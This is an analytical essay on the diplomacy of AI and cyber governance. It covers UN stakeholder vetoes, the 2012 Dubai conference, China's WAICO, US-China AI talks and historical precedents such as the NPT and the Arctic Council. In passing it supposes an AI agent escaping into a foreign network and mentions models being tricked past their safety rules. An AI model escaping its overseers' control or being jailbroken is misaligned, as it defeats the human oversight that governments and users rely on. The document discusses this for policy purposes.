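Western governments generally treat companies, researchers and campaign groups as independent participants. Russia, China and Iran regard international security as a matter for states, and want governments to be able to keep particular groups out. They may distrust these groups partly because officials who rarely hear organisations at home contradict the government assume that foreign ones follow orders too. The Russian Federation (2022) told a UN meeting that some supposedly independent experts "fulfill political orders". It cited a Harvard index of national cyber power, which it said unfairly presented Russia as an organiser of cyberattacks.

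The disagreement is narrower than such speeches suggest. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026) reports that in talks on a permanent UN cyber forum, France, the United States, Brazil, Iran and China all accepted that outsiders should have "a voice, not a vote". They disagreed about which outsiders to admit and whether a single government could refuse them. Ghana, a democracy, joined Russia and Iran in preferring the UN's existing accreditation procedure.

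The convener has to turn these positions into working rules, and different people pay for each of them.

| Task | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Checking applications, and arguing about the rules | The secretariat, and every delegation if the argument delays the work |
| Objections | Lost expertise and long consultations | Excluded groups, the chair, and states that rely on outside advice |
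| Speaking rights | Meeting time | Delegations, and groups that travel far to speak for a few minutes |
| Visas and travel | Fares, hotels and security checks | Participants, their sponsors and the host country |
| Open or closed sessions | Less frank bargaining if open, less scrutiny if closed | Negotiators if open, the public if closed |
| Publishing records | Transcription, and more guarded speeches | The secretariat, volunteers and delegates |

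### Objections in the UN cyber talks

The UN's first open-ended working group on cybersecurity, which finished in 2021, kept most non-governmental groups out of its formal sessions. Its successor, which ran until 2025, failed to adopt a programme of work at its organisational session in June 2021. Hardly anyone disputed the programme's content. But adopting it would have closed the session and made the rules on participation harder to change later, as Mráz and Filipová explain. In April 2022 the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, proposed a compromise, which the group accepted.

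The attendance rules appear on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Open-ended Working Group on security of and in the use of information*. Organisations that already had consultative status with the UN only had to give notice that they wanted to attend. Other organisations could attend only if no state objected. An objecting state had to tell the chair but did not have to give its reasons. States were asked to use this power "judiciously".

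In June 2022 the group accepted 54 of the 86 organisations that needed approval, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. Another 17 came in through their consultative status. Russia blocked 27 organisations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Reaching Critical Will's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor* reports that Ukraine objected to a few Russian groups, saying it thought they had ties to the Russian government, and that Russia gave no reasons for its objections.

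The rejected applicants included FIRST, an association of teams that respond to cyberattacks, and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 150 companies including Microsoft and Dell. The coalition learned of its rejection on 30 June, less than four weeks before the next session, according to its *Industry Perspective Rejected*. SIPRI contrasts these efforts to keep companies out with the hardware and software services that companies were supplying to governments that year.

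The permanent successor, called the Global Mechanism, kept the single-state objection when it began work in 2026, and states used it more.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 86 | 92 |
| Rejected | 32 (37%) | 50 (54%) |
| Organisations to which Russia objected | 27 | 43 |

The 2026 figures come from *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). Hakmeh and Kaspar's own organisations were among the 50. The exact total is uncertain, because a youth representative told the July session that states had objected to more than 60 groups. On these figures, Russia accounted for about 85% of the rejections in both years, so most of the increase came from Russia.

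Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that poorer governments lose most, because rich ones can consult their own companies and pay for their own research. But in 2022 Alexandra Paulus, whose Berlin think tank Russia had blocked, told SC Media that groups from Africa, Latin America and Asia might now have more influence, although many could not afford to attend regularly.

### Workarounds and the permanent rules

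Gafoor's main workaround was to hold informal meetings, which groups could attend without accreditation. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict addressed him and the delegates in July 2022 despite a veto (*ELAC Intervention*, 2022). That December, Russia thanked him for an informal meeting that had let several Russian groups take part, and complained that other countries had blocked organisations merely for being Russian. The workaround therefore helped both sides, which probably made it easier to keep. But informal meetings were less useful to the speakers, because groups without accreditation usually spoke after many delegates had left the room, according to SC Media.

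Governments can also put outside experts on their own delegations, as Hakmeh and Kaspar recommend. The experts can then take part even if another state objects to them, but they may have to follow the delegation's instructions.

The successor's rules, which UNODA publishes, make objections more visible but keep the veto. The chair must pass on any reasons to all member states and can spend up to three months trying to resolve an objection. The chair may then propose admitting the group, but only if there is consensus, so the objecting state can still refuse. Portugal suggested a majority vote as a fallback, according to Mráz and Filipová, but the final rules did not include one. Accreditation now lasts for a whole five-year cycle, so successful applicants don't have to repeat the process during that time.

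A rejection need not be permanent. FIRST was one of 14 accredited organisations that asked to speak in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Each had four minutes, for a total of 56 minutes. If the week followed the usual UN timetable of ten three-hour meetings, that was about 3% of the time. This is so little that saving time can't be the main reason for opposing these groups.

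The speeches also show that non-governmental speakers aren't always independent of governments. The Moscow State Institute of International Relations, which trains Russian diplomats, called for legally binding agreements on information security, as the Russian delegation did. Other speakers raised commercial spyware and internet shutdowns, subjects that many governments would rather avoid.

Excluded groups may have their best chance to take part in the UN Global Mechanism's two thematic groups, on cyber threats and on capacity-building. States agreed to let people join these meetings online as well as in person, and the UN treats such meetings as informal. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) concludes that objections therefore don't apply there. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also wants to include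 outside groups, but *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian information-security association NAIIS, calls her position "debatable" and says that not all states support it. NAIIS had itself taken part in her informal online meeting a few days before the plenary. The thematic groups were due to meet for the first time in December 2026, and only the plenary and review conferences can act on their recommendations.

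### Visas, closed doors and records

Accredited experts may also need a visa and travel money to attend a meeting. Under a 1947 agreement with the UN, the United States must not impede travel to the New York headquarters by delegates from governments, representatives of organisations with consultative status or others whom the UN invites on official business. Even so, in October 2019 Russia and Iran held up the work of the General Assembly's disarmament committee because some of their delegates had not received American visas. In the cyber talks, several states suggested meeting in places such as Geneva, Nairobi or Bangkok, and the final rules encourage governments to pay for participants from developing countries. Online meetings are cheaper, but they offer fewer chances to talk to delegates in the corridor.

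Open sessions let outsiders see who is obstructing, but delegates may find it harder to make concessions when people at home are watching. The small expert groups that first discussed cyber norms met in private, whereas the working group of 2021–2025 webcast its main sessions and published proposals. At the autonomous weapons conference of November 2026, delegates moved most of the work into closed informal sessions, and outsiders had to rely on leaks and interviews to learn who objected to what.

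Volunteers sometimes do the work of publishing records. Developing Capacity, a British organisation, supplied unofficial transcripts of the cyber group's meetings. The UN now produces automatic transcripts, which cost little but can contain misleading errors. The July 2026 transcript garbles the name of the Moscow institute three times, once as "McGill University", so a reader searching for McGill could attribute the Russian institute's statement to the Canadian university.

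### The Dubai conference of 2012

The dispute over participation and state authority grew much larger in December 2012, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Only governments could vote. Companies could pay to join parts of the ITU's work, but most campaigners needed a place on a national delegation. The United States brought more than 100 delegates, many of them from companies.

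Russia, China and several Arab states proposed that governments should have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, was running the system of names and addresses under a contract with the American government, so supporters could say they were challenging American control. Opponents feared the proposal would help governments censor the internet.

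The ITU did not make most negotiating documents public, so two researchers at George Mason University had set up a website, WCITLeaks, to publish them. The proposal appeared there during the conference, and its sponsors withdrew it within days. The leak may not have been decisive, because the United States and its allies would have opposed the proposal anyway.

ITU officials had promised to work by consensus. But late one night the chair asked for a show of support for a non-binding resolution on the internet and then treated it as adopted. The next evening Iran called a vote on a sentence about states' right of access to international telecommunication services, which passed by 77 to 33 with eight abstentions. The United States, Britain and others announced that they would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did so. The treaty did not mention the internet, but its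 opponents thought that its articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages could justify controls on content.

Companies had interests as well as expertise in this dispute. Google collected more than three million signatures for a petition in favour of a "free and open" internet. It also had money at stake, because European telephone companies wanted large websites to pay them for carrying traffic. A host can limit the influence of such interests by asking speakers to declare them and by inviting companies that would gain from different outcomes.

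### Companies in Geneva and Shanghai

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was more open than the cyber talks, because the General Assembly resolution that set it up admitted governments and all relevant stakeholders, according to Digital Watch's *July-August 2025 in retrospect* (2025). But Capelouto (2026), in *Token diplomacy*, reported that the heads of the leading American AI laboratories were absent from that week's AI gatherings in Geneva, which included a large ITU technology fair. The most prominent American chief executive there was Marc Benioff of the business-software company Salesforce. Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented. China sent a large delegation of officials and executives, who promoted free Chinese models to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia.

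Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did address the Security Council. They may have had little reason to attend the Geneva talks, which were not going to produce rules for their companies. The incidents involving OpenAI's agents had also become public between the two meetings. Whatever the reason, a forum that is open to developers may still not hear from the ones it most needs.

The World AI Conference in Shanghai works by invitation and paid exhibition space, so no foreign government can veto a participant, but the Chinese organisers control the programme. In 2025 the exhibitors included Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon, and the Canadian AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke. In its action plan on AI governance, published at that conference, China also called for companies and other groups to participate. Beijing therefore seems to welcome outsiders when it chooses them, but a group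 that campaigns against Chinese censorship would probably not receive an invitation. Hosts in democracies are selective too. In 2023 more than 100 British and international organisations signed a letter complaining that the Bletchley Park summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

Companies can explain their technology but can't speak for their governments. In June 2026, sudden American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models disrupted work at foreign companies and governments that used them, Capelouto reported. In Shanghai the next month, the heads of Chinese laboratories told an Asia Society researcher that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing their models. News agencies were reporting at the time that Beijing was considering limiting exports of the most advanced Chinese models. A forum that relies on a company's promise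 of access also needs a commitment from that company's government.

### Legislatures and other critics at home

A host or negotiator also has to deal with people at home who oppose any contact with a rival. Some can only protest, as Liz Truss did in her letter against inviting China to Bletchley. Legislatures can withhold money or make contact illegal.

The clearest example is the Wolf Amendment, which the Republican congressman Frank Wolf added to an American spending law in April 2011. It stopped NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies, or to host official Chinese visitors, unless Congress specifically authorised it. Wolf cited spying and China's treatment of religious minorities. Congress has renewed the restriction in later spending laws, but now lets NASA go ahead if it certifies to Congress in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the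 contact poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not involve officials directly implicated in human rights abuses.

The amendment ended cautious moves toward cooperation in space. In 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao had called for talks on human spaceflight, and NASA's head, Charles Bolden, had visited China in 2010. Some contact has continued. NASA discussed observations of China's 2019 landing on the far side of the Moon with Chinese scientists, and in 2023 it told Congress that NASA-funded researchers would apply to study lunar samples that China had collected. Two American universities gained access to samples in 2025. But each of these modest exchanges requires legal work, and some officials avoid contact altogether.

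Officials sometimes went further than the law required. In 2013 NASA managers refused to let Chinese scientists attend a conference on planets outside the solar system at a NASA centre in California. Several prominent American astronomers said they would boycott it. Wolf then wrote to NASA that his amendment covered only bilateral dealings, not a conference open to many countries, and NASA reversed the decision. The incident shows how such laws can discourage even the contact they permit, since an official who wrongly refuses contact usually risks less than one who wrongly allows it. It also shows that officials can sometimes use multilateral forums to meet people they could not easily meet bilaterally.

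It's harder to say whether the amendment achieved its aims. China has since built its own space station and brought back samples from both sides of the Moon, so the ban did not stop its programme. Supporters can reply that China might have progressed even faster with NASA's help. NASA and China had cooperated so little before 2011 that nobody can know how much joint work the law prevented.

The amendment matters for AI because it also covers the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios now heads. In 2011 the office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials, and Congress's auditors concluded that it had broken the law. The Justice Department took the view that Congress could not constitutionally restrict the president's conduct of diplomacy in this way.

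Legislatures can also limit what negotiators may offer. During the Dubai conference, the US House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 for a resolution against government control of the internet. The vote made the American refusal more credible but left the delegation little room to accept a compromise. Rivals notice such limits, and in 2026 Chinese contacts told Asia Society's researcher that they were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. He thought one of the first problems Washington had to solve was the lack of a domestic coalition able to sustain an agreement.

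### When critics are right

Critics have less reason than governments to overlook an agreement's faults, because governments can be too eager to announce one. For example, the United States, Japan, the EU and others negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret between 2008 and 2010. After drafts leaked, campaigners and legal scholars argued that it could encourage surveillance of internet users and restrict trade in cheap medicines. The European Parliament rejected it in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39. Supporters thought the fears were exaggerated, but the negotiators had weakened their own position by leaving the public to learn about the text from leaks.

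Independent experts can also notice when a promise is weaker than it seems, for instance because it would let a developer test one version of a model and release another. Officials who depend on that developer for technical advice may miss this.

This scrutiny is less disruptive when it comes early. Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that comments have less influence once a text has taken shape. If a host publishes an early draft and asks for written comments, critics can raise objections before governments have traded concessions over the wording. A host can do this with a declaration or a reporting format, but not with test methods that could help an attacker. A government can instead show those methods to a few legislators and independent experts with security clearance. The public has to trust these reviewers because they can't explain everything they saw, but they can still refuse to endorse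 a deal that looks good only in its summary.

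## Dividing the work among forums and keeping it going in a crisis

Hardly any forum is good at both open drafting and confidential technical work. Governments can reduce friction by spreading the work over several forums, so that a dispute in one doesn't stop work in the others.

### Which forum for which task

| Forum | Work that suits it | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral talks | Dangers that only two powers can control, such as accidents with their most advanced systems | Two governments can talk quickly and in private | A dispute about something else can stop the talks |
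| Clubs | Detailed rules and test methods | Members trust one another enough to exchange details | The rules don't reach rivals outside |
| Universal forums | Legitimacy, and capacity-building for poorer states | Every government can take part | Slow decisions and vague texts |
| Track II dialogues | Ideas that no government will yet propose | Governments can disown the result | The participants can't commit anybody |

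Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival states, often with their governments' knowledge. A Washington think tank and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security for seven years. Two former American officials who take part, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, explain its uses in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman says governments keep "total deniability" about the results, and that serving officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of one question. Both men are defending their own project, though Hass admits some meetings seem to make no progress.

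The Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met during the Cold War, show that such talks can give governments a usable idea without settling their political dispute. In September 1962, scientists from both sides suggested placing sealed, unmanned earthquake recorders in each other's countries to help detect nuclear tests. Three months later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. But the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the kind the recorders were meant to detect.

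### What it costs to use many forums

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg counted more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI governance in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They found that these bodies differ little in what they do, as Guey and colleagues report. This suggests governments have mostly added forums without deciding which should do what, though some overlap is useful because one forum can continue if another stalls.

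Dividing the work among many forums is hardest on small delegations. If a foreign ministry has two officials working on AI, they have about 90 working weeks a year between them. If following one forum properly takes eight of those weeks, including travel and consultations at home, they can follow 11 forums and do nothing else. A large ministry can send a different team to each. Adding forums can therefore increase the influence of rich states even when every state has an equal vote.

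Governments can also take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the answer they want, which is known as forum shopping. In the 1980s, developing countries were resisting stronger patent and copyright protection in the UN's intellectual property agency, so the United States and its allies moved the rules to the trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. The resulting agreement took effect in 1995. Developing countries then used the same tactic, taking the issue of medicine prices to the World Health Organization and elsewhere. In 2001, after some fifteen years of argument, they obtained a declaration from trade ministers that the agreement should not stop governments from protecting public health.

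### One central body or many

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to examine whether governments should concentrate AI governance in one institution. A central body would avoid duplicated work and have more political weight. It might also discourage forum shopping and keep policies consistent, depending on its design.

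But Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warned that a central body could be slow and hard to reform, and would struggle to combine demanding rules with wide participation. Trade talks illustrate the problem of speed. The first round under the GATT treaty, in 1947, took less than a year, while the round that began in 1986, which had more than 120 participants by the end, took over seven. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the number of participants is only part of the reason. They concluded that a well-designed central body could do good, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than having many bodies. The consensus rule in the talks on autonomous weapons is an example of this kind of lock-in.

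They expected fragmentation to last for now, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate. The UN's proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues" is meant to help them do so. A central authority looks even less likely now than in 2020, because the United States openly rejects the idea. Edelman heard people in Geneva call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He replied that if governments can't keep up with AI, international organisations may find it even harder.

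Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) explains why states keep creating new international bodies. Governments that dislike an institution's rules usually try to change them from inside. If that fails and they have a credible alternative, they may move the issue to another existing body, or they may found a competing one, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. One of their cases is the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Germany, Denmark and Spain promoted because they thought the International Energy Agency neglected wind and solar power. The new agency began in 2009, and the two agreed to cooperate three years later, so competing bodies can later work together.

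### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's new organisation in Shanghai is the most important current case. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the city's World AI Conference, along with a thirteen-point action plan. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to a list published by the Russian agency RIA Novosti, ten were African and the others included Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV. The total reached 38 by mid-August.

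The organisation has been slower to start work than to gain members. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to approve it and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November. The Russian site Klerk gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

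SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that WAICO's Council of members makes decisions and may admit observers, while a Secretariat carries out the decisions. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian uses of AI, according to a Kazakh summary. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that WAICO's stated functions include bringing technical standards closer together, helping different systems work with one another and supporting open-source software.

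The offer appeals to poorer countries because it addresses the shortage their governments put first. President Xi promised 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. He also announced an AI weather-warning system. Membership involves no test of political values. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. A small delegation might also save effort by preparing common positions with other members. Guey and colleagues, who describe the organisation as "a caucus with an address", think this is its most likely role.

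China's offer of 1,000 training places a year is small when divided among countries. The 37 other signatories would get about 27 each if the places went only to them, but the pledge covers developing countries in general.

Critics fear the organisation's indirect influence more than any rules it might write. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is building parallel institutions to make state control of information seem normal. An organisation that trains officials and coordinates standards can gradually change what those officials regard as good practice, and its members can then promote the same ideas in the UN. Caster is especially concerned about Serbia, a European founding member.

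Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, however, thinks the organisation mostly gathers under one name what China was already doing with individual countries, and says little is known about its funding or how it works. She also thinks it could encourage better testing of Chinese models as more countries adopt them. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into breaking their safety rules than comparable Western ones.

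Blablová's doubt seems better founded than Caster's fear for now, because the organisation has hardly begun to train anyone. The term "competitive regime creation" also describes the organisation only partly. China isn't a frustrated outsider at the UN, since it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and says it wants the UN to remain the main channel. The term fits better in relation to the Western clubs that China has never joined.

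### Pax Silica and the unsent letter

Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, started in December 2025 with seven founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026, and by August its declaration had 25 signatories, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

According to the same outlet, the letter that American officials were reportedly drafting was for the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, the pro-growth text that 35 governments issued in June. The draft warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

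Much about the letter remains unconfirmed. The draft was undated, officials had not sent it by mid-August, and it did not name China or the Shanghai organisation. Reading it as a demand that countries choose between two camps is therefore an interpretation, though a reasonable one. The figure of 35 also seems to include the United States, which would be the sender rather than a recipient.

The two groups overlap less than the draft implies, since Pax Silica secures materials and chips while the Shanghai organisation offers training and common standards. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Shanghai organisation in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that the new body could become a leading international institution. A country in Kazakhstan's position may want both to export minerals to the United States and to learn to use free Chinese models. If Washington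 made such countries choose, it might gain some loyalty, but it would also lose members who could tell it what the other group was doing.

Countries with more technology of their own have other ways to avoid choosing sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, side with one power only on some subjects, and offer themselves as intermediaries. Tran argues that when two great powers can't verify each other's claims, a capable third country could gain influence by certifying systems for both. All three countries have joined Pax Silica, and none is among the 37 countries that RIA Novosti and CCTV named as signatories of the Shanghai agreement. This fits partial alignment, but it may make China less willing to accept them as neutral certifiers.

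### The American and Chinese talks

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the Biden administration never held a second round. Hass called the attempt "shambolic" because the two sides had not prepared an agenda and arrived with different expectations. Even so, Biden and Xi made their joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024.

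Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, a few days before Xi came to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. It did not explain what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

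The missing definition is a serious problem. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement listing the events each had to report to the other, including accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon and unidentified objects on missile-warning systems. Without such a list, an American official who learns that an AI agent has escaped into a Chinese network has to decide under pressure whether to admit it.

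China presented the dialogue as an addition to its UN policy. A reporter asked whether bilateral talks were closer to what the United States wanted. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

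Bessent gave the fullest outline of the dialogue in remarks prepared for a New York audience on 10 November. He said both sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), published by the news aggregator Head Topics. Such an exchange would be more sensitive than an incident notice. Six days later the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

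Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. On 20 November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and firing them that way would break the first version but probably not the second.

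VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the AI understanding. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin did make a joint written declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews, so they could evidently agree on a text when they wanted one. The account of the understanding comes from one American official, and neither The Straits Times nor VOA quotes a Chinese official confirming it. On the day Bessent described it, American delegates in Geneva were helping to weaken a mandate on autonomous weapons. Washington may find an oral understanding with a rival easier to accept than a process that could end in a treaty.

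| Promise | Where it comes from | Known result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | White House, September; China confirms that it will talk | The leaders met again, but no report of a separate session has appeared |
| Incident channel | White House, September | No public definition of an incident and no known use |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, 10 November | An expectation, with no known exchange |
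| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | An oral understanding, reported by one side |

The talks have produced few results that outsiders can check. There may be others in private, and an emergency channel could be valuable even if nobody has used it yet. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Track II experts could write these scenarios, since a government might hesitate to describe how its own systems could fail.

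### How two identical drafts became a treaty

If the United States and China agree on a rule, they may want other countries to follow it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for turning a bargain between two rivals into a rule for nearly everyone. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired an 18-member disarmament committee in Geneva, with eight members from outside both alliances. The two chairs each proposed a draft treaty in 1965. They disagreed mainly about an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The United States let the plan lapse, and by the end of 1966 the two countries had privately settled most of the treaty's wording.

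On 24 August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. They had not agreed on inspections, so they left that article blank, which let the committee start on the rest.

The countries giving up the bomb then asked for something in return. Non-aligned states obtained a firmer promise of help with civilian nuclear technology and an article obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Italy and others objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final text provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should continue, with regular reviews in between. West Germany and its neighbours, which already had a joint inspection system, won the right to deal with the IAEA as a group.

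In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India, a member of the Geneva committee that negotiated it, abstained and has never joined. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. Many countries that joined complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their promise to disarm, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document.

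If the United States and China drafted a joint agreement on AI, other countries would probably make similar demands, asking for computing time and training instead of reactors. But the two have less reason to write one, because they are competing to supply the world with AI. In 1967, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have the bomb. Washington and Beijing are more likely to agree on a narrow danger that neither profits from, such as models that help terrorists make a pathogen.

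The treaty also survived a crisis soon after governments signed it. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and the US Senate postponed its vote until the following March. Neither government abandoned the treaty, which took effect in 1970.

### How the Arctic Council survived a rupture

A signed treaty can survive a period of bad relations more easily than a forum that depends on regular meetings. The eight states with Arctic territory founded the Arctic Council in 1996 to cooperate on the environment and sustainable development. The Council is a useful test because it works by consensus and Russia was chairing it when Russian forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

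On 3 March 2022 the seven members of the Arctic Council other than Russia stopped taking part. In June they restarted projects that didn't involve Russia, but this left a large gap because about half of the Arctic coastline is Russian. Norway took over the chair in May 2023 with Russia's agreement. That August all eight states agreed that the council's working groups, which study subjects such as pollution and wildlife, could make decisions in writing. In February 2024 they agreed to let the groups meet again online. Russian and Western experts could then work on shared projects while their governments avoided almost all political contact.

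Several features of the council made this possible. Its founding declaration excludes military security, so its members did not have to discuss the war at its meetings. The working groups had their own tasks and staff, and a permanent secretariat in Norway kept the records. The chair also changed every two years, which gave the seven an acceptable moment to return. The Barents Euro-Arctic Council, a nearby forum with many of the same members, did worse. Russia left it in September 2023, complaining that Finland had not confirmed Russia's turn as chair.

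Rival states find it harder to cooperate on AI than on environmental subjects such as polar bears. Measurements of ice or mercury give neither side a military advantage, and climate scientists want the other side's data for their own work. Only some AI work has these features, such as agreeing on vocabulary or testing how models behave in different languages. A host that wants a technical group to keep meeting through a crisis should start it on that kind of work.

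### Designing a forum to last

Technical groups need mandates that run for several years and don't depend on a yearly communiqué. Otherwise, a dispute between ministers over wording on sovereignty may also stop work on incident forms. The groups can meet without ministers and report to a secretariat between summits. The military AI summits have no such permanent structure, so their work is harder to continue if nobody offers to host the next one.

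Forums should have fallback procedures for when members can't agree or won't meet. In March 2022 Russia refused to extend the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, which needed consensus to continue, so the mission had to close just when there was most to monitor. A rule that work continues unless members agree to end it would have protected the mission from a veto, though Russia might never have accepted the mission on those terms. For less sensitive work, a host can arrange in advance for written decisions, online meetings and a deputy who takes over if members won't deal with the chair.

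The American and Chinese incident channel needs such a rule more than most forums. In August 2022 China suspended several military contacts with the United States after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two sides restored them only after their leaders met in November 2023. In February 2023, after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that closes during a dispute is of little use for an accident that might happen at the same time. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, tested it with hourly messages, and used it in 1967 during the war between Israel and its neighbours. The United States and China could agree never to suspend the AI channel over other disputes, and could test it regularly so that an ordinary message causes no alarm.

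Rotating the host spreads the expense and prevents one country from controlling the agenda, but it also leads to repeated disputes over who hosts next. Russia blocked Estonia from chairing the OSCE in 2024, and members settled on Malta only a month before the term began. Choosing hosts two years ahead, as Velasco and colleagues recommend for the AI summits, would reduce this risk, especially if the forum also named a backup host that both rivals could tolerate.

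A member can stop a forum by withholding money as effectively as by using a veto. When UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the United States to stop paying its 22% of the budget, and the agency had to cut its programmes. Russia suspended its payments to the Arctic Council in 2024. A new AI body could limit each member's share and build a reserve. If no member pays more than 15% and the reserve equals a quarter of the yearly budget, the reserve can cover the largest contributor's payments for 20 months. The limit would require other members to pay more from the start, which poorer ones may resist. But they would gain some independence, since a member that pays for nearly everything can get its way without a veto.
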